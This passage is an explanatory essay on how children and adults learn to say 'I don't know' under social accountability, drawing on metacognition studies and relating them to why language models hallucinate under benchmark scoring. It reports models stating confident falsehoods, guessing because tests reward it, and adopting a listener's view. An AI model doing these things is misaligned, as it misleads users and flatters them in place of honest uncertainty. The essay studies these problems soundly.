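# What social accountability teaches people about saying "I don't know", and what carries over to language models

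## What does it take to say "I don't know", and why ask how people learn it?

Metacognition means that a person or system monitors what it knows and uses this to decide what to do or say. Admitting ignorance depends on it, because a speaker has to notice a gap in their knowledge before they can admit it. Psychologists have studied how eyewitnesses, students and professional analysts do this, and how their behaviour changes when they must answer to others for what they say. The same questions now come up for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they sometimes state plausible falsehoods with complete confidence, which researchers call hallucinations.

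In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday, told it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their explanation starts with how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one. Students marked this way bluff too. But people, they wrote, learn the value of expressing uncertainty outside school, "in the school of hard knocks", while models are always taking a test.

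Kalai and his co-authors did not test that claim about human psychology or cite a study for it. The closest they come to supporting it is an aside that anyone who makes up birthdays will soon be embarrassed. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), omits the sentence about hard knocks but keeps a narrower claim that people guess more in exams than in everyday settings. People could do this even if everyday life had taught them nothing, simply by following the rules of whatever situation they are in.

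Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across a large body of text. In post-training, they try to make it useful and reliable, often through reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scored answers more likely. Developers also compare versions of a model on public sets of questions called benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

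Their case for changing how benchmarks score models follows from the arithmetic of the marks and does not need the remark about people. The remark suggests that ordinary life already teaches people to admit ignorance, in a way that engineers might copy. Some researchers think that people learn metacognition from one another. *Knowing Ourselves Together*, by Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), proposes that metacognition has cultural origins, and *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* speculates that people start without it and learn it largely through talk, stories and pictures. Exams may also be a poor place to look for the skill. In the experiment behind *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, young children judged their own knowledge better than usual when a partner really needed the information, although the task also differed from the usual test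 question in how much cooperation it called for. None of this establishes what people learn from one another about admitting ignorance, since other people could just as easily teach a child to hide doubt.

### From doubt to speech

Getting from not knowing to saying so takes three steps: monitoring one's doubt, deciding whether to answer, and choosing what to say to this particular listener. Each can fail while the others work. Suppose a visitor asks a resident when the last bus leaves. The resident may feel sure it leaves at 11.30 although the timetable changed last month, which is a failure of monitoring. She may doubt the time but give it anyway, even though a wrong answer would leave the visitor stranded, which is a failure of deciding. Or she may reasonably decide to answer but choose the wrong words, saying "11.30" when "around half past eleven, but check" would have been more helpful.

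In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) measured the first two steps separately. They gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question and rate how likely each answer was to be right. The second time, they could skip questions, and they earned one shekel for each right answer and lost either one or ten for each wrong one, depending on their group. In the first round, the students had rated the answers they later chose to give as 89% likely to be right on average, and those they later held back as 29% likely. Confidence was a better predictor of whether they gave an answer than of whether it was right. On open questions with the smaller penalty, the freedom to skip raised the share of given answers that were right from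 47% to 76%.

So the students' decisions followed their monitoring closely, which is fine as long as the monitoring is sound. People who can't tell when they should abstain gain little from being willing to do so. In a second experiment, with 30 students, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently say is Sydney. On the deceptive questions, the students' average confidence was 32%, but they were right only 12% of the time. They still relied on their confidence to decide whether to answer, and required about as much of it as they did on ordinary questions. *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat, 2014) reports that the option to skip raised the accuracy of the answers students gave from 28% to 75% on the ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on the deceptive ones.

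Two properties of monitoring are easy to confuse. The first, calibration, is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. Suppose a woman answers twenty questions. She says she is 70% sure of ten answers and gets seven right, and she says she is 90% sure of the other ten and gets nine right. Her calibration is perfect. If she had got only six of the second ten right, she would have been overconfident, because her confidence would have been higher than her rate of being right. If she had instead said 80% for all twenty questions and got the same sixteen right, her calibration would still be perfect, but her confidence would not help her pick out the four wrong answers to withhold. She would lack the second property, which lets a person gain accuracy by abstaining. Koriat and Goldsmith call it resolution, and it is how well a person's confidence separates their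 right answers from their wrong ones.

### When answering pays

Abstention means declining to answer, usually by saying "I don't know". Whether it is the better choice depends on the stakes as well as on the doubt. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer minus L, where L is the error penalty. Someone whose chance of being right is p can expect, from answering, a score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

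Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when p(1 + L) is greater than L. Dividing by 1 + L gives the answering threshold:

p > L / (1 + L).

For a person who is 60% sure, the rule works out as follows.

| Error penalty L | Answering threshold | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |

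The person's knowledge is the same in every row. With no penalty, even someone who is 1% sure should answer, so we can't tell from a bluff on such a test whether the test-taker sensed the doubt. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule in reverse, picking a threshold t and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (their 2025 text prints 2 by mistake).

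In the first Haifa experiment, students adjusted their thresholds to the penalty in the right direction, but too little. The penalties were 1 and 10, for which the ideal thresholds are 0.50 and 0.91. From the pattern of answers given and withheld, Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the students used 0.61 and 0.84 on average. Both gaps may be somewhat misleading. The estimation method yields an upper bound, so the extra caution at the low penalty may be smaller than estimated. At the high penalty, students may have guessed more because the experimenters had promised that nobody would have to pay any losses. These students gave about 27 answers each and got roughly one in ten wrong, which would leave a typical participant with winnings close to zero. Anyone who suspected this had little to lose from another guess.

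The students at least knew the penalty for a wrong answer, but in ordinary life people have to work it out from the situation, and it varies widely. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a figure for how much weight a lift can carry. A person can therefore judge her own knowledge well, reason well about the odds, and still answer when she should not, because she has misjudged how much an error will harm the listener.

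### Choosing the words

The scoring rule above allows for a right answer, a wrong answer or none, but a speaker can also give an answer and express doubt about it. Expressed uncertainty covers anything a speaker says about their doubt, including abstaining, hedging and stating a probability. A speaker who abstains cannot be wrong, but the listener learns nothing about the matter itself. A hedge such as "I think" or "probably" gives the answer and signals doubt, but the listener has to guess how much. A stated probability specifies the amount, and anyone who collects enough of a speaker's probabilities can check them for calibration. Yet a well-calibrated probability can still be useless and sound absurd, as when Kalai and colleagues imagine a speaker announcing that she is 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday.

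Speakers can also protect themselves by being vague, such as by saying "early evening" instead of 6.15. The listener's needs directly affect this choice. Philip Higham and his colleagues told some participants to imagine that they were the only witness to a crime and that the police needed information very likely to be correct. They told others that there were several witnesses and that the police were looking for leads. Goldsmith and colleagues report that people in studies of this kind are willing to give precise answers with less confidence in them when precision is worth more.

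The adaptation has a limit. Rakefet Ackerman and Morris Goldsmith asked people questions so hard that any answer broad enough to be safe would have been ridiculous, for example that the French Revolution took place between the years 1000 and 2000. Participants tended to give fairly precise answers in which they had little confidence. When they could also answer "don't know", they used that option to avoid the dilemma, though some still gave precise answers that they hardly believed. Ackerman and Goldsmith suspected a social norm against saying "don't know" too often, because it can seem unhelpful or uncooperative, but their experiments did not test this. If they are right, everyday conversation penalizes people for abstaining, much as exams do, which would weaken the claim that people learn to say "I don't know" in the school of hard knocks.

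### What the hard knocks consist of

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one will have to justify one's judgments to others. As Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) write in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, "virtually everyone must answer to someone for something". In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers distinguish varieties of accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. Under outcome accountability, others judge people by whether their answers proved right, while under process accountability they judge how well people reasoned, whatever the result. A surgeon whose patient dies after a sound operation fares badly under the first standard and well under the second.

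Four mechanisms could teach people to say "I don't know": feedback, penalties, audiences and reputation. Feedback is finding out whether you were right, as a driver does when a confidently chosen shortcut leads to a dead end. If it teaches anything, it should teach monitoring. A penalty is a punishment for being wrong, such as a fine for a bookkeeper who guessed at a tax figure. It raises the threshold for answering next time, even if the bookkeeper's sense of what he knows stays as poor as before. An audience is whoever hears the answer, and it affects what people are willing to say. A pupil may tell a friend that she is lost but not admit it in front of the class. Reputation makes one answer affect later dealings, as when a mechanic misdiagnoses two cars on the same street and the neighbours take theirs elsewhere.

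Someone caught inventing a birthday may meet all four within a minute, which is perhaps why the example seems so persuasive. Often only some of them are present. A commentator can have a large audience and a growing reputation while nobody checks the predictions, in which case errors bring no penalty and confidence may be rewarded. Even where accountability does operate, it doesn't reliably improve judgment. Tetlock and Mellers count better calibration among its documented benefits, and greater defensiveness and a readiness to commit more to a failing course of action among its documented harms. They also point out that it can change how people think, or only what they say they think. An employee who has learned to sound modest in front of a sceptical manager may be no better than before at telling which of her answers are wrong.

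## How do children learn to say it, and when do they start to hide it?

Children can show that they don't know something before they can say so. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems*, a review of how gesture and intonation develop, describes a project that recorded 64 American children every four months from 14 to 42 months of age. The researchers looked for the "flip", in which a child turns both palms upwards and out to the side. By 22 months a fifth of the children had used it to signal ignorance, and by 42 months almost half had. Spoken statements such as "I don't know" appeared between 22 and 26 months and then quickly became common. *Gesture and Meta-Ignorance* (Bartz, Rowe and colleagues, 2017) also reports that the gesture comes before the words. The gesture can't be a necessary step, though, since more than half of the 64 children never made it in front of the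 researchers.

In *'I Don't Know'*, Harris, Yang and Cui (2017) examined every utterance containing the verb "know" or its Mandarin equivalent from two English-speaking children and one Mandarin-speaking child, from late infancy to the age of three. The children used the verb to affirm knowledge, to deny it and to ask about it, mostly in connection with whatever they and the other person were talking about. They hardly ever mentioned what a third person knew. Three children are a very small sample, but the pattern was the same in two unrelated languages. It suggests that children first use "I don't know" to tell the other person to look elsewhere for the answer, rather than as a stock phrase for getting out of a conversation.

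Toddlers also tend to say "I don't know" when a choice is hard. In the experiments in *How toddlers make decisions under uncertainty*, two-year-olds had to find a target, such as an animal, in one of two partly covered pictures. When the two pictures were alike, they made more mistakes and switched their gaze between the pictures more often. They were also most likely to turn to the experimenter for help and say "I don't know" on the hardest trials.

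Holding back an answer is more demanding than feeling unsure, since the child also has to act on the doubt. Lyons and Ghetti (2012), in *I Don't Want to Pick! Introspection on Uncertainty Supports Early Strategic Behavior*, tested this with 88 children aged three to five. The children saw ambiguous drawings and were asked to point to a particular object, such as a cup or a car (UC Davis, *'I don't want to pick!' Preschoolers know when they aren't sure*). They then pointed to a confident or doubtful face to show how sure they were. In one version of the task they had to choose a drawing, and in another they could decline to pick. They were most likely to decline on the drawings they had been unsure about when they had to choose, and this improved their overall accuracy. Children who monitored their uncertainty better were also better at withholding wrong answers, even after Lyons and Ghetti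 allowed for differences in impulse control. The design resembles the one Koriat and Goldsmith used with students in Haifa.

Three-year-olds find this harder when the question is about their memory. In *Don't Look at My Answer*, 81 three- to five-year-olds memorised items, took a test on them, rated their confidence and chose which answers to submit for a possible reward. The four- and five-year-olds were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, but the three-year-olds were not.

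Where the ability comes from is less clear. Leckey, Selmeczy and Ghetti (2025) investigated this in *Two-year-olds’ visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring*. They showed 176 children aged 25 to 34 months a series of pictures, then asked them to pick the familiar picture from pairs in which the other one was new. As a group, the children did no better than chance. About a year later, 157 of them returned for a similar task and also pointed to one of three images to show how confident they were. The researchers measured each child's monitoring as average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong.

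The toddlers who had looked back and forth between the two pictures more often at age two had better monitoring at age three (standardised coefficient 0.25). Those who had remembered more at two also did better later. Leckey and colleagues had predicted that slower toddlers would become better monitors, since hesitation can be a sign of doubt, but the faster ones did. The average gap in confidence at three was only 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of these children had therefore barely started to monitor their memory, and the study can only help to explain why some were ahead of others. *Toddlers' visual exploration during decisions predicts uncertainty monitoring 1 year later* (Leckey, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar link. A child who compares the options before choosing may be gathering the evidence that their confidence is later based on.

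### A glimpse of the toys

Children who can say "I don't know" at two still mistakenly claim to know things several years later. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape From Metaignorance*, played hiding games with 92 Austrian children aged two to seven. In one game, the experimenter hid a toy in a box without ever showing it to the child. In another, he showed the child two toys, then put one of them in the box behind a screen. In a third, the child looked into the box and saw the toy. Each time, he asked whether the child now knew which toy was inside "or do you not know". The correct answer was no in the first two games and yes in the third. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

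| Age | Toy never shown | Two toys shown, one hidden | Toy seen in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 97 | 22 | 88 |
| 4 | 84 | 31 | 97 |
| 5 | 80 | 35 | 100 |
| 6 | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Even the youngest children readily admitted ignorance when they had seen nothing. But once they had seen the two things that might be in the box, most children under six claimed to know which one was inside. The experimenter then asked whether they really knew or were just guessing. Of the 45 children under six who had claimed to know and were asked this, only five ever admitted to guessing, compared with 21 of the 23 six- and seven-year-olds in the same position.

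Rohwer and colleagues considered two explanations. Young children might judge the risk of being wrong acceptable when there are only two toys, or they might notice that an answer comes to mind easily and mistake that ease for knowledge. To distinguish between these explanations, a second experiment showed 101 children two, three, five or ten toys before one was hidden. A guess is right half the time with two toys but only one time in ten with ten, so children who cared about the risk should claim to know less often as the number of toys grows. The number of toys made no significant difference to how often children claimed to know, at any age.

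This is a failure of monitoring. These children don't consider their chance of being right, so they have nothing to compare with the answering threshold from the previous section. Adults have a milder form of the same problem. They too feel surer of answers that come to mind easily, which may have helped mislead the Haifa students on the deceptive questions. Giving children a finer way to express doubt doesn't correct the error either. Rohwer and colleagues cite an experiment by Bradford Pillow in which five-year-olds used a rating scale to say how certain they were of the colour of a hidden ball. They had seen two balls of different colours and didn't know which was where, yet they gave ratings of around 80%. The same children gave ratings below 20% for the names of unfamiliar objects.

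Rohwer and colleagues thought the children were not showing off, because a child who wants to seem knowledgeable should also claim to know when no toys have been shown, and hardly any did. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a child who has seen two toys can bluff believably, while one who has seen none would have to make up an answer.

Children can also say "I don't know" correctly without much understanding of why they don't know. When the toy had never been shown, children under six who admitted ignorance could give a proper reason, such as that the lid had stayed closed, only 21% of the time. Six- and seven-year-olds could do so 81% of the time. Acting on a known gap also seems to come later. In *Children’s subjective uncertainty-driven sampling behaviour*, de Eccher, Mundry and Mani (2024) taught 67 five-year-olds, 66 children aged six to nine and 50 adults made-up names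 for six aliens. They asked which names each person knew, then let everyone choose three to hear again. All three groups had some sense of what they had and hadn't learned, but only the older children and the adults tended to pick the aliens whose names they had said they didn't know. Oddly, those who did this more were no more accurate on the final test.

### A partner who needs to know

In the hiding games, the experimenter asked children where a toy was even though he had hidden it himself. Asking a question when you already know the answer is strange outside school and the laboratory, so Marlene Meyer and her colleagues in Göttingen gave the adult a reason to ask. In the experiments reported in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, one adult hid one of three toy animals in a box and left the room. A second adult, who would win a sticker only if she named the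 right animal, asked the child for help. The child sat in front of either a clear window, through which the animal was visible, or a blurry one.

In a first study, with 66 children, the partner asked whether the child could tell her which animal it was, and the researchers counted any sign of doubt, including shrugs and a questioning tone. Three-year-olds showed doubt on 84% of the trials with the blurry window and five-year-olds on 89%. In the second study, with 64 other children, the partner asked, "Do you know which animal it is?", and the researchers counted only explicit denials of knowledge. Three-year-olds denied knowing on 81% of the blurry trials and five-year-olds on 61%. The children almost never denied knowing when they could see the animal, so they weren't just saying no to everything.

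Those rates are very different from the 22% in Rohwer's youngest group. To find out how much of the difference was due to the partner, Meyer and colleagues ran two more studies, each with about 30 three-year-olds. When they replaced the blurry window with a solid wall, removing the visible reminder that the children couldn't see, children still admitted ignorance 63% of the time. When they also removed the partner and had the adult who had hidden the animal ask the question, the rate fell to 45%. That last change isolates the social setting, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). With groups this small, the partner could matter a good deal or not at all. The 45% is also well above what earlier studies found without a partner, so something else about the task must have helped. Perhaps it was the box, whose different sides made the contrast between seeing and not seeing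 obvious.

Another possible explanation is that children back down when an adult presses them. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020) report in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions* that children do this when the person asking already knows the answer. A child who backed down for this reason would look modest without having noticed any gap in their knowledge. But this doesn't explain much here, because in the studies with a partner, about 90% of the correct admissions came in reply to the first question, before any follow-up.

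The warm-up is harder to rule out as an influence on the children's honesty. Before the partner studies began, the children learned that it was acceptable to say they weren't sure, and the adults made clear that child and partner could help each other. None of the four studies varied this permission on its own. The game also made honesty easier, because a wrong tip would lose the partner her sticker, while the child lost nothing by admitting ignorance.

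An earlier experiment suggests that children can show doubt when informing someone else, even if they claim to know when asked directly. In *Young Children’s Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, three- and four-year-olds could choose whether to tell another person what was in a box. When they had only partial information, they told that person less often and made more gestures of uncertainty. But when the experimenter then asked the same children whether they knew, they said they did.

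The five-year-olds in Göttingen denied knowledge less often than the three-year-olds, which is puzzling because any growth in ability should have had the opposite effect. By five, some children may have begun to find not knowing a little embarrassing, but a single difference between two groups of 32 is weak evidence for that. The two age groups also gave similar results in the looser first study, and the five-year-olds' answers depended partly on whether they had the clear window first.

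If children begin to hide their doubts in these years, they might also say "I'm sure" more often as they get older. In *When children can explain why they believe a claim*, Hermansen, Mathisen and Ronfard (2024) told 174 Norwegian children aged four to seven surprising things, such as that the smallest of three rocks was much heavier than the others. They then asked whether each claim was true and whether the child was sure. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, older children said "sure" more often, but the effect was small, with age accounting for under 3% of the variation.

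The details suggest that the older children weren't bluffing. They rejected the adult's surprising claims more often than younger children did. Seven-year-olds were surest when they rejected a claim, whereas four-year-olds were surest when they accepted one. When Hermansen and colleagues asked some of the children for reasons, the older ones gave much better answers, such as that bigger things are usually heavier. A seven-year-old who is sure that a pebble doesn't outweigh a boulder has good reason to be. Rising certainty is therefore a poor measure of how much children hide their doubts unless researchers also know whether the certainty is justified.

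### How children judge someone who doesn't know

During these years, children also form opinions of people they hear admit ignorance or make mistakes. Those opinions make up a speaker's reputation among children, which matters here because classmates are a large part of any child's audience.

In a 2017 study by Tamar Kushnir and Melissa Koenig, some three- and four-year-olds watched a woman say that she didn't know the names of familiar things, and others watched her give wrong names. According to *Preschoolers' Evaluations of Ignorant Agents are Situation-Specific* (Varhol, Kushnir and Koenig, 2019), children were afterwards willing to learn new things from the woman if she had admitted ignorance, but not if she had been wrong. At this age, then, an error harms a speaker's standing more than an admission of ignorance does, at least when the child can recognise the error.

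In that experiment, however, the children had nobody else to learn from. Varhol and colleagues gave 41 preschoolers a choice between two women in a series of videos. One couldn't name a ball, a cup or a shoe, and the other only exchanged greetings, so the children couldn't tell how much she knew. The children then saw new objects and decided which woman to ask and which to believe. They picked the ignorant woman about 32% of the time when learning what an object was called, and about half the time when learning what it was for. They shared their stickers equally between the two women, and when asked who knew more, they split almost evenly.

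That 32% partly reflects how the answers were scored. Children who said "I don't know" or made up a name counted as not choosing the ignorant woman. When asked whom to believe, children gave these answers as often as they sided with the other woman. Still, children who wanted to find out a name seemed to prefer asking the other woman. The penalty for admitting ignorance was narrow and sensible, since someone who can't name a shoe is a bad source of names. The children also didn't treat her honesty as a reason to trust her on other matters.

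A preschooler knows that a ball isn't called a cup, so these children could check what the speaker said. Children's judgments change when they can't check. In *The better part of not knowing*, Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015) showed more than a hundred children, from kindergarten to sixth grade, pairs of self-described experts answering the same question. Some questions had an answer that could be found, such as how many keys a piano has, while others did not, such as how many leaves there are in Yellowstone National Park. One expert always gave an exact number, and the other said he didn't know because nobody could answer precisely. The children had to say which one was the better expert.

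All ages preferred the expert who gave the answer when it could be found. On the impossible questions, the share who chose the honest expert rose from 28% of kindergarteners and 27% of first graders to 47% in second and third grade, 74% in fourth to sixth grade and 90% of adults. The fuller journal version, *The better part of not knowing* (2016), reports the same pattern for predictions about the future.

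In a second experiment, Kominsky and colleagues tested whether young children pass over the honest expert because they don't realise that nobody can count the leaves. Before judging the experts, 55 children aged five to eight rated how hard it would be to find out some closely related facts, on a line from "easy" to "hard". Even the five- and six-year-olds rated the impossible questions as clearly harder than the others, but minutes later they chose the honest expert only 24% of the time. The seven- and eight-year-olds did so 43% of the time. Once the analysis accounted for age, the children's ratings didn't predict their choices.

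The researchers suspect that young children can't yet suppress a strong pull towards whoever sounds confident. They note that this kind of self-control improves a great deal between five and ten, although they didn't measure it. Five-year-olds may also think an expert's job is to give answers, so an expert who gives none has failed, even with a good reason. The honest expert in the study explained why the question was impossible to answer. Kominsky and colleagues expect that a bare "I don't know", without that explanation, would rarely strike anyone as a mark of expertise.

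For a six-year-old speaking to other six-year-olds, the lesson is that admitting ignorance is safer when the listeners can spot a wrong answer. When they can't, as with the number of leaves, an exact number earns more respect than the truth, and no one will complain about it later.

### Wanting to look smart

None of this shows that children notice what impresses other people and adjust their behaviour to it. To do that, they need to understand that people may act in certain ways to seem clever. Kayla Good and Alex Shaw examined this understanding in *Being Versus Appearing Smart* (2022), a set of five studies with 576 children aged four to nine. Older children expected a child who wanted to look smart to avoid asking for help in public, but not in private.

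Older children understood that asking for help can make a person look less smart to whoever is watching. They predicted that people who care about looking smart would ask for help less often in public than in private. If they had simply thought such people dislike help, they should have predicted less of it in both settings. The same reasoning applies to saying "I don't know", which can also make a person look less smart.

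The studies show that by the middle years of primary school, children understand enough to hide their ignorance. They would expect a gap in their knowledge to matter when classmates are listening, which is also when teachers tend to ask questions. But the studies don't show that children start to hide their ignorance at a particular age, for two reasons. First, Good and Shaw's participants were predicting what a character in a story would do, and people often understand a motive well before they act on it, or act on it without being able to explain it. Second, asking for help differs from admitting ignorance in reply to a question. A child who asks for help draws attention to the gap unprompted, whereas a child who is asked a question has to say something, and may find it easier to be honest than to invent an answer.

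### When a question has no answer

This matters to police officers, doctors and other adults who interview children, because a child witness may feel obliged to answer a question about something she never saw. In *On Asking Children Bizarre Questions* (1980), Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions such as whether milk is bigger than water. Most of the children answered, and many gave reasons. They seem to have assumed that the adult had a sensible question in mind and tried to work out what it was.

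In *Helping Children Correctly Say "I Don't Know" to Unanswerable Questions* (2011), Amanda Waterman and Mark Blades tested whether it helps to tell children that they may say "I don't know". Children aged six and eight took part in a classroom event and later answered questions about it, some of which they couldn't answer from what they had seen. Those who were told beforehand that "I don't know" was acceptable gave that reply to the unanswerable questions more often, and they gave just as many correct answers to the answerable ones.

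The second finding matters most for encouraging honesty, because an instruction that merely made children timid would also have reduced their correct answers. The children must have monitored their own knowledge well enough to drop mainly the answers they had no basis for. They had bluffed partly because they misunderstood what the adult wanted. In a second experiment, Waterman and Blades also found that letting children first describe the event in their own words led to more appropriate "don't know" replies to unanswerable yes-or-no questions. So social pressure was only part of the problem, and a better-organised memory also helped.

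Even small changes in wording affect how children answer. In the Norwegian study, Hermansen and colleagues found that children expressed more uncertainty when the question offered "not sure" before "sure". But explicitly offering the option of not knowing isn't enough when a child doesn't realize she is missing information. Rohwer ended the question by mentioning that the child might not know, and most of the children under six who had seen the two toys still claimed to know.

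Practice may help children express uncertainty in ways that permission alone can't. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* reviews earlier work in which three-year-olds could use pictures of confident and doubtful people to report uncertainty, but only after some training with the pictures or after experiences designed to make them notice their own doubt. Such training teaches a child to connect a feeling with a way of expressing it, but she may not use what she learned at home or in class, without the pictures and with other people possibly listening.

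### Do children learn to know themselves from other people?

In their account of the cultural origins of metacognition, Heyes and colleagues argue that training builds much of the ability rather than only sharpening what is already there. They accept that other animals monitor their own uncertainty, but they think people learn from one another how to tell such inner signals apart, interpret them, and communicate them to others. On this view, a child might feel something when an answer is slow to come, and learn what the feeling is about from a parent who says "you're not sure, are you?"

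Infants seem to monitor something like their own uncertainty long before anyone could have taught them to in words. Leckey and colleagues describe several examples. At 12 months, children who have to find an unfamiliar toy by its name pay closer attention to an adult who has been right before. At 20 months they turn to a parent for help more often when a memory decision is hard, and at two and a half they ask for help more often after a wrong choice than after a right one. *Kids as young as two can judge the reliability of their own* (Young, 2022) describes an eye-tracking study in which toddlers showed awareness of how reliable their word knowledge was, years before they could talk about it. Baer and Kidd conclude that using certainty to guide learning is an early skill rather than an advanced one.

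Some researchers see these behaviours as a basic form of metacognition that is automatic at first and becomes conscious once language and other abilities develop. Others think infants are only avoiding risky options, which they could do without representing their own knowledge. On this view, a toddler who looks at her mother when a choice is hard may be responding to the difficulty of the choice, much as she would slow down on a steep slope.

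If the first group is right, people start life with some form of metacognition. That wouldn't refute the narrower claim that Heyes and colleagues make, because they never said that infants lack monitoring. Testing their claim requires studying the step from sensing to explicit judgment, where the evidence is thin and mixed.

The study that followed two-year-olds for a year offers some evidence against a large role for conversation. If children learn to recognise doubt by talking about it, toddlers who use more words for mental states should become better monitors. Leckey and colleagues found no such link. Three-year-olds' understanding of other people's minds didn't predict monitoring either, but the way toddlers looked at the pictures did. This is not a strong test, because the researchers measured how much the children themselves talked about mental states, while the theory is about what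 they learn from others. The three-year-olds also showed so little monitoring on average that its causes would be hard to detect.

Training studies give some support to the other side. Leckey and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers taught preschoolers about other people's thoughts and beliefs, and the children also got better at judging their own memories. So social teaching can improve explicit metacognition, but this doesn't show that children normally acquire it that way, since they might also develop it without being taught.

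The sharpest change in any of these studies came between five and six, when the rate of correct answers about the half-glimpsed toys jumped from 35% to 93%. Austrian children start school at about six. At school, adults ask them many questions, and they quickly find out whether their answers were right. This could teach them to notice when they are guessing, even though Kalai and colleagues blame school for teaching people to bluff. But age and schooling rise together, and Rohwer and colleagues didn't set out to separate their effects. One way to do so would be to compare children of almost the same age who fall on either side of the cut-off date for starting school.

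## Does having to answer to others make people's confidence more accurate?

Adults have to explain their answers too, as when a doctor goes over a diagnosis with a colleague or a sales manager defends a forecast to the board. From the early 1980s, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how merely expecting such a conversation affects people's judgment. In a typical experiment, all participants do the same task. The experimenter promises some of them that their answers will be anonymous and tells the others that they will have to justify theirs in an interview. The experiments differ in whether people hear about the interview before or after they see the evidence, and whether they know what the interviewer thinks.

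In one of the earliest of these experiments, published in 1983, participants judged the evidence from a murder trial, and some of them expected to be interviewed. Those who expected an interview remembered more of the evidence than the others and, unlike them, didn't give too much weight to whatever they had read first. But Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of an article that Tetlock wrote in 1985, notes that expecting an interview helped only if people knew about it before they read the evidence. Someone who finds out afterwards has already formed an impression and may have forgotten the details that would correct it.

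### Preparing for questions

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) predicted that people would respond to accountability in three ways. People who know what their listener thinks and haven't yet committed themselves would move towards the listener's view, because that is easiest. If they don't know what the listener thinks, they would try to anticipate a critic's objections, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. Once they have taken a position, they would put most of their effort into justifying it.

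To test this, the researchers asked 325 people for their opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action, nuclear weapons and university tuition fees. Some answered anonymously. The rest expected to defend their opinions on tape to another participant. The experimenter described that participant as consistently liberal, described them as consistently conservative, or gave no description. Some people wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and others afterwards. The researchers rated the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A person who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, while one who felt torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. The results supported all three predictions.

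Only self-criticism gives people a good reason to revise how sure they are. People who adopt the listener's view, as language models also tend to do, haven't examined the evidence any more closely. Defending an earlier position can be worse, because the person collects arguments for only one side. Tetlock and his co-authors cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. So a strict board could make a manager think more carefully before a decision and then make it harder for her to admit that the decision was wrong.

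### Predicting a stranger's answers

Tetlock and Kim studied confidence directly in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987). Participants read how real people had answered some of the questions on a personality test and wrote a short sketch of each person. They then predicted each person's answers to further questions and said how confident they were in each prediction. One group worked anonymously, a second learned before reading the test answers that they would have to justify their impressions, and a third learned this only after reading them.

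People who knew from the start that they would be held accountable made more accurate predictions, and their confidence was closer to how often they were right. They also wrote more complex sketches, and this complexity statistically accounted for part of both improvements. People who found out after reading the answers did no better than the anonymous group.

The benefit probably came from how the early group read the evidence, not from a wish to sound modest. The late group also expected an interview when they rated their confidence, so they had the same reason to sound modest, but expecting the interview did not make their confidence more realistic. A reader who notices that someone is talkative among friends but nervous with strangers can better predict how that person will act at a party, and also has a reason to be less sure of the prediction.

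### When thinking harder makes judgment worse

More thought helps when people would otherwise jump to conclusions, but it can hurt when most of the available information is useless. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some were told only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others were also told irrelevant facts, for example that he played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In an earlier check, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these facts useless for predicting grades.

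Irrelevant facts tend to weaken people's predictions, an effect psychologists call dilution. The researchers told the students to predict the university average, about 3.0, if they thought they had no useful information. The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0 in either direction.

| What the students knew about Robert | Anonymous | Expecting an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
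| Hours plus irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours plus facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Hours plus facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

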